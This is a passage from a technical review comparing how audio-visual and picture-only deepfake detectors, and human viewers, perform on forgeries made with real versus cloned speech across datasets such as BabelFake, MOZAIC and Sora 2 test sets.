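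Suppose a forger makes the same clip twice, once with real speech and once with cloned speech. A synchrony check should do worse on the cloned version if the worry is right, and better if the opposing argument is right. A sound-only detector should do better than chance on the cloned version if it recognises traces of cloning. A picture-only detector should score the same on both versions, unless the soundtrack changes how well the software draws the mouth.

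### The same generators with real and cloned speech

BabelFake comes close to this experiment because five of its video generators appear with both real and cloned speech. LatentSync, KeySync and MuseTalk are lip-sync programs, while AvatarForcing and PersonaLive animate portraits. For the cloned speech, four text-to-speech programs read the original clip's transcript in another participant's voice. Besides the face swaps, Segna and colleagues made lip-sync forgeries and portrait animations, for a total of 379,582 fakes based on recordings of 496 people in five languages.

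None of the detectors in the table had trained on BabelFake. Each cell gives the AUC with cloned speech, then with real speech.

| Generator | Average of four audio-visual detectors | SpeechForensics | AVH-Align, trained on FakeAVCeleb | Average of two picture-only detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSync | 73.1% / 56.3% | 82.3% / 49.3% | 58.4% / 57.7% | 74.7% / 60.3% |
| KeySync | 62.3% / 52.9% | 67.1% / 43.8% | 53.3% / 57.8% | 62.4% / 55.5% |
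| MuseTalk | 78.7% / 75.2% | 84.9% / 69.9% | 65.8% / 78.1% | 82.8% / 79.4% |
| AvatarForcing | 78.9% / 74.0% | 85.5% / 75.7% | 77.5% / 84.2% | 76.0% / 68.4% |
| PersonaLive | 80.7% / 78.8% | 97.0% / 87.7% | 70.8% / 82.7% | 69.5% / 70.0% |

Segna and colleagues report an average of 58.6% for LatentSync with real speech, but that figure leaves out SpeechForensics. Including it, as the other rows do, gives 56.3%.

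On average, the audio-visual detectors did worse with real speech on all five generators. The difference was 17 points for LatentSync, 9 for KeySync and 2 to 5 for the others. This favours the opposing argument, but the average is a poor test of synchrony because two of the four detectors cannot detect a mismatch between sound and picture. Both are versions of (B)RAVEn, which has separate speech networks for sound and picture. Segna and colleagues averaged each network's output over a four-second clip, joined the two results and trained a weighted sum on them. Such a sum can add up traces from each channel but cannot detect a mismatch between them, as the earlier example of an *m* and closed lips showed.

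SpeechForensics is a better test because it uses only the match between lips and voice. It detected forgeries better with cloned speech than with real speech in all 20 pairings of a video generator with a voice-cloning program. With real speech, it did no better than guessing on videos made with LatentSync and KeySync.

The version of AVH-Align that learns only from real videos also measures only how well the sound and picture match. Its AUC was higher with cloned speech than with the original soundtrack for four of the five generators, and almost the same for AvatarForcing. But all ten AUCs were below 34%, so AVH-Align mostly rated the fakes as better matched than the real videos. A small delay between sound and picture in the webcam recordings could explain this. AVH-Align does not correct for delays, and lip-sync software may remove them by generating new lip movements in time with the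 sound.

AVH-Align's results on face swaps also suggest that timing matters. A face swap keeps the original motion and sound, so AVH-Align should have scored similarly on all four face-swap programs. Its AUC was 36% and 39% on two of them, but only 9% to 10% on the two that Segna and colleagues ran through the program FaceFusion, which may have changed the timing slightly when it saved the files.

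The results from SpeechForensics and AVH-Align suggest that the forged lips fitted cloned speech less well than real speech. But both detectors use embeddings from AV-HuBERT, which was trained on natural speech, so synthetic speech may get a lower match score even when the lips fit it perfectly. These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The choice of real speech also matters. Segna and colleagues say the authentic soundtrack was preserved, so the lip-sync programs apparently redrew the mouth to match what the speaker had actually said. The jaw, cheeks and head already moved with those words, which would make the forgery unusually hard to detect. A forger who wants to change someone's words would have to use other speech. The detector by Zong and colleagues still caught nearly all forgeries that kept the original speech, although it had trained on the same lip-sync program.

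### Detectors that went the other way

When trained on labelled fakes from FakeAVCeleb, AVH-Align did better with real speech than with cloned speech on four of the five generators. On MuseTalk, its AUC was 78.1% with real speech and 65.8% with cloned speech. The pattern reversed when the same detector was trained on MAVOS-DD, a multilingual collection of forgeries. It then did better with cloned speech on all five generators, and its AUC on MuseTalk was 60.0% with real speech and 75.7% with cloned speech. The design and the test clips were the same, so the different training data must account for the reversal. The FakeAVCeleb result is therefore weak evidence that detectors in general lose a useful mismatch when the voice is synthetic.

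Picture-only detectors had an average AUC on LatentSync 14 points higher with cloned speech than with the original soundtrack. These detectors don't use sound, so the frames themselves must have differed. Segna and colleagues suggest that synthetic speech lowers the quality of the video. The original soundtrack may also make the software's task easier, because the new mouth can move almost exactly as the old one did. A badly drawn mouth would look more suspicious and match the voice less well, so part of SpeechForensics' gain may have the same cause.

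PersonaLive helps to separate the two effects because it takes facial movement from a video, not from the sound. Changing the soundtrack should therefore not change its frames, and the picture-only average was almost the same with cloned speech (69.5%) as with real speech (70.0%). SpeechForensics's score still rose from 87.7% with real speech to 97.0% with cloned speech. Presumably the lips still followed the timing of the original speech and did not match the clone, which is the kind of mismatch a synchrony check detects best.

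Detectors also performed poorly in tests with real soundtracks by Hu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *MVAD*. They trained AVH-Align, LipFD and AVFF on videos from one talking-avatar generator that used real sound and tested them on videos from three others. All three detectors were right about half the time, and AVH-Align classified every clip as fake. The tests don't show how much the real sound contributed, because the generators were also unfamiliar and there were no matching clips with cloned speech.

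SpeechForensics had the highest overall AUC on BabelFake, 79.8%. It led in all five languages, with AUCs from 77.5% in Italian to 83.8% in Spanish, though the hardest language varied by detector. Its AUC was 81.1% for white speakers and 74.7% for other speakers, the largest gap between groups that Segna and colleagues found. After training on BabelFake, AVH-Align reached 97.4% on people it had not seen before, compared with 93.5% for a picture-only detector and 80.0% for a sound-only one.

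### Traces in the voice

Cloned speech contains traces that sound-only detectors can use, but a detector can wrongly treat them as signs of real speech. A version of (B)RAVEn trained on DeepSpeak had AUCs of 65% to 69% on clips with cloned speech and 50% to 52% on the matching clips with real speech. A version trained on MAVOS-DD had AUCs of only 38% to 44% on the clips with cloned speech, meaning it tended to rate cloned voices as more genuine than real ones.

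A version of AVH-Align trained on labelled fakes from AV-Deepfake1M depended even more on the choice of voice. Across the five video generators, its AUC was between 57% and 77% with speech from the voice-cloning program ChatterBox, but between 12% and 23% with speech from FishAudio2, another cloning program. The choice of cloning program affected the AUC far more than the choice of video generator. A forger could therefore defeat this detector by changing only the voice software.

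In these tests, the cloned speech also had new timing. In *MOZAIC*, Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026) kept the timing fixed and used voice conversion to replace each speaker's voice with that of another person of the same sex, leaving the words unchanged. They produced every clip in all four combinations of real and fake picture and sound.

Raza and colleagues also controlled for the traces a vocoder can leave. Voice software often ends with a vocoder, which turns a compact description of speech into a sound wave. The researchers passed the genuine voices through the same vocoder and still labelled them real. In an early version of the dataset, vocoder traces alone separated real from converted voices with an AUC of 83%. With the processed genuine voices, the AUC was 50%.

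The best trained detector, an adapted version of a general audio-visual network called PE-AV, still identified the correct combination for 98.4% of the clips, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Since neither timing nor the vocoder could explain this accuracy, the detector had probably learned other traces of voice conversion. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that some traces remained. The detector may also have detected when a face and a voice did not seem to belong to the same person.

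Accuracy fell to 78.3% on clips from a face-swap program that was not used in training. There was no comparable test for voices, because a single program made all the converted speech. The 98.4% result shows that a detector can recognise a replaced voice without using timing, but not whether it would recognise a voice made by unfamiliar software.

General-purpose AI models did much worse, especially at detecting fake voices. Raza and colleagues tested twelve models that accept both sound and video, without training them on forgeries. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified which of the two, if either, was fake in 35.6% of clips. It was right for 43.6% of the clips in which only the picture was fake, but for 7.5% of those in which only the voice was.

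Adding the picture seemed to make one of the twelve, Qwen3-Omni, less accurate. With sound alone, it told real from converted voices with 58.6% accuracy, counting the two kinds equally. With both, its accuracy was 51.8%, close to chance.

### How viewers respond to the new voice

Real sound also made most of the BabelFake forgeries more convincing to people. In a study by Segna and colleagues, 51 viewers fluent in the clips' language rated 1,036 videos. The deception rates below are the shares of fakes that viewers rated "real" or "probably real". The last two columns give approximate AUCs, calculated from these rates and the viewers' false alarm rate of 12.4% under the bell-curve assumption.

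| Generator | Deception rate, cloned speech | Deception rate, real speech | Viewers' AUC, cloned speech | Viewers' AUC, real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSync | 26.9% | 66.7% | 89% | 70% |
| KeySync | 38.1% | 63.3% | 85% | 72% |
| MuseTalk | 41.4% | 50.0% | 83% | 79% |
| AvatarForcing | 48.3% | 43.5% | 80% | 82% |
| PersonaLive | 7.2% | 26.9% | 97% | 89% |

The figures for real speech are imprecise, since each comes from only 23 to 30 videos. For LatentSync, 20 of 30 fakes with real speech passed as real (95% interval 49% to 81%), compared with 21 of 78 with cloned speech (18% to 38%). That difference is too large to be explained by chance. The intervals for KeySync, 46% to 78% with real speech and 30% to 47% with cloned speech, overlap slightly, but chance would still rarely produce such a gap. The differences for MuseTalk and AvatarForcing could easily be chance.

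One published figure for LatentSync must be wrong. On the scale from 1 (real) to 4 (fake), Segna and colleagues give its fakes with real speech a mean rating of 3.17. But two thirds of these clips had ratings of 2 or less, so even if all the others had a 4, the mean could not exceed

(2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 4 ≈ 2.67.

All 108 LatentSync clips averaged 2.80, and the 78 of them with cloned speech averaged 3.05. This implies an average of about 2.15 for the other 30, so the intended figure was probably 2.17.

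The results for LatentSync, KeySync and PersonaLive fit Cooke and colleagues' finding that viewers catch more fakes when both picture and sound are synthetic. A cloned voice can sound unnatural, and in BabelFake it also belonged to someone other than the person on screen. The choice of voice program also seemed to matter. For AvatarForcing, the deception rate ranged from 38% with FishAudio2 to 61% with Qwen3-TTS, although each figure again comes from only about 30 clips.

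BabelFake also allows a comparison between people and audio-visual detectors on recent forgeries, but only a rough one, because the viewers judged a small selection of the clips. By the estimates in the table, the viewers beat the average audio-visual detector in all ten cases. SpeechForensics matched or beat the viewers in three cases, all with cloned speech, and did worse in the other seven. These detectors had not been trained on BabelFake. After training on it, AVH-Align scored 97.4%, which is higher than nearly all of the viewers' figures.

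The forgeries that fooled viewers were not always the ones that were hard for detectors. Across generators and types of soundtrack, detector AUCs tended to be lower where deception rates were higher, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.48). For instance, when viewers rated CanonSwap face swaps, they mistook half of them for real videos, while the audio-visual detectors' average AUC on CanonSwap was 77%.

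### Voices from actors and from software

A synthetic voice can also make a forgery more convincing, depending on what voice the forger would otherwise use. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 2,215 people, using speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In one experiment, 302 people judged forgeries of 16 invented speeches. Each speech had two versions, one voiced by an actor imitating the president and one by text-to-speech software trained on the president's own voice.

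Viewers identified 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a software voice. They recognized 86% of the real speeches as real. When Groh and colleagues compared the two fake versions of each speech, the version with the software voice was significantly harder to detect for 5 of the 16 speeches.

This is consistent with the BabelFake results because the comparison is different. An actor's voice is natural speech, but it belongs to the wrong person, and most American viewers know how Biden and Trump sound. In BabelFake, the real speech came from the person on screen, whom the viewers had never heard. A good clone may therefore be more convincing than an impersonator but less convincing than a genuine recording. The order could be different for a detector that looks for traces of speech synthesis. An actor's voice has none, so only the picture, the lip match or a comparison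 with the president's real voice could expose the forgery.

Another of the experiments suggests why the voice matters so much for these speeches. The 501 participants were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 64% when they watched silent video and 81% when they only listened. With both sound and picture they reached 86%, so adding sound to the silent video helped much more than adding the picture to the sound.

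### Sound and picture generated together

The worry is strongest when one system makes both the voice and the face, as several now do. According to *OmniVChat* (2026), Sora 2 generates video with synchronised dialogue, Veo 3.1 makes video with sound from text and reference images, and Wan 3.0 produces clips with sound of up to 30 seconds. DF26 includes clips from Veo 3.1, but Shykula and colleagues removed the sound.

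A few researchers have tested audio-visual detectors on such clips with the sound intact. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leave No Stone Unturned*, paired 1,905 real YouTube clips with fakes from six commercial generators. Veo 3.1 generated its fakes from a caption and one frame of the real video, and Sora 2 from a caption alone. Seedance 1.0 kept the original soundtrack and animated a frame to fit it. The table compares the detectors' AUCs on these clips with results on KoDF, the older Korean collection.

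| Detector | KoDF | Seedance 1.0, real sound | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAD | 86.9% | 59.3% | 67.1% | 61.9% |
| AVH-Align | 90.1% | 49.0% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| AVFF | 95.5% | 74.4% | 60.6% | 50.2% |
| HAVIC | 98.9% | 81.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| RealForensics (picture only) | 93.6% | 65.7% | 58.2% | 59.3% |

HAVIC, Peng and colleagues' detector, trains first on real videos and then on fakes from FakeAVCeleb, as AVFF does. Both did worse on Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 than on Seedance, as feared. AVAD and AVH-Align, which check only the timing and match of lips and voice, did slightly better on those two. The picture-only detector also lost most of its accuracy on all three generators, so the lack of a mismatch between lips and voice can't be the only reason for the low scores.

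A smaller test by Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026), in *ExposeAnyone*, also shows shared difficulty with new generators. They used Sora 2 to imitate three well-known people who had made their likenesses available for it. They based the prompts on captions and transcripts of real videos to keep the content similar. The test has 36 fakes and 36 real clips, each eight seconds long.

SpeechForensics had an AUC of 61.1%, compared with an average of 77.9% on four older collections. AltFreezing, which uses only the picture, fell much further, from 90.3% to 27.3%. AVAD scored 8.3%, so it nearly always rated the real clips as more suspicious than the fakes. The voice and lips in the Sora 2 clips may have been synchronized more consistently than in ordinary web videos. But AVAD scored 61.9% on the Sora 2 clips that Peng and colleagues made, so its result depends heavily on which real and fake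 clips are tested.

Neither test ran the same generator once with its own sound and once with real speech, a comparison BabelFake made for five older-style pipelines. BabelFake includes UniAVGen, which can generate sound and picture together, but Segna and colleagues used it only to animate portraits to real speech. It is therefore unclear how much joint generation weakens a synchrony check beyond the effect of an unfamiliar generator.

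Shiohara and colleagues avoid relying on synchrony by asking whether the person on screen moves like the person they appear to be. Their detector, ExposeAnyone, starts with a model that predicts facial expressions from speech. They adapt it to one person using genuine videos, then measure how well the general and the adapted versions reconstruct the expressions in a suspect clip:

score = error of the adapted model / error of the general model.

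If the error is 0.8 for the model of this person and 1.0 for the general model, the score is 0.8, which suggests that the clip is genuine because including this person's habits improved the prediction. An imitation with different habits might give errors of 1.1 and 1.0, for a score of 1.1. Dividing by the general model's error corrects for speech that is hard to predict whoever is talking.

ExposeAnyone reached an average AUC of 94.4% on the Sora 2 clips, and 84.7% for the hardest of the three people. On the older collections, removing the sound lowered the average AUC only from 95.2% to 93.7%. The detector can only check videos of people for whom it has trustworthy footage, and for the Sora 2 test it had 40 genuine clips of each person.
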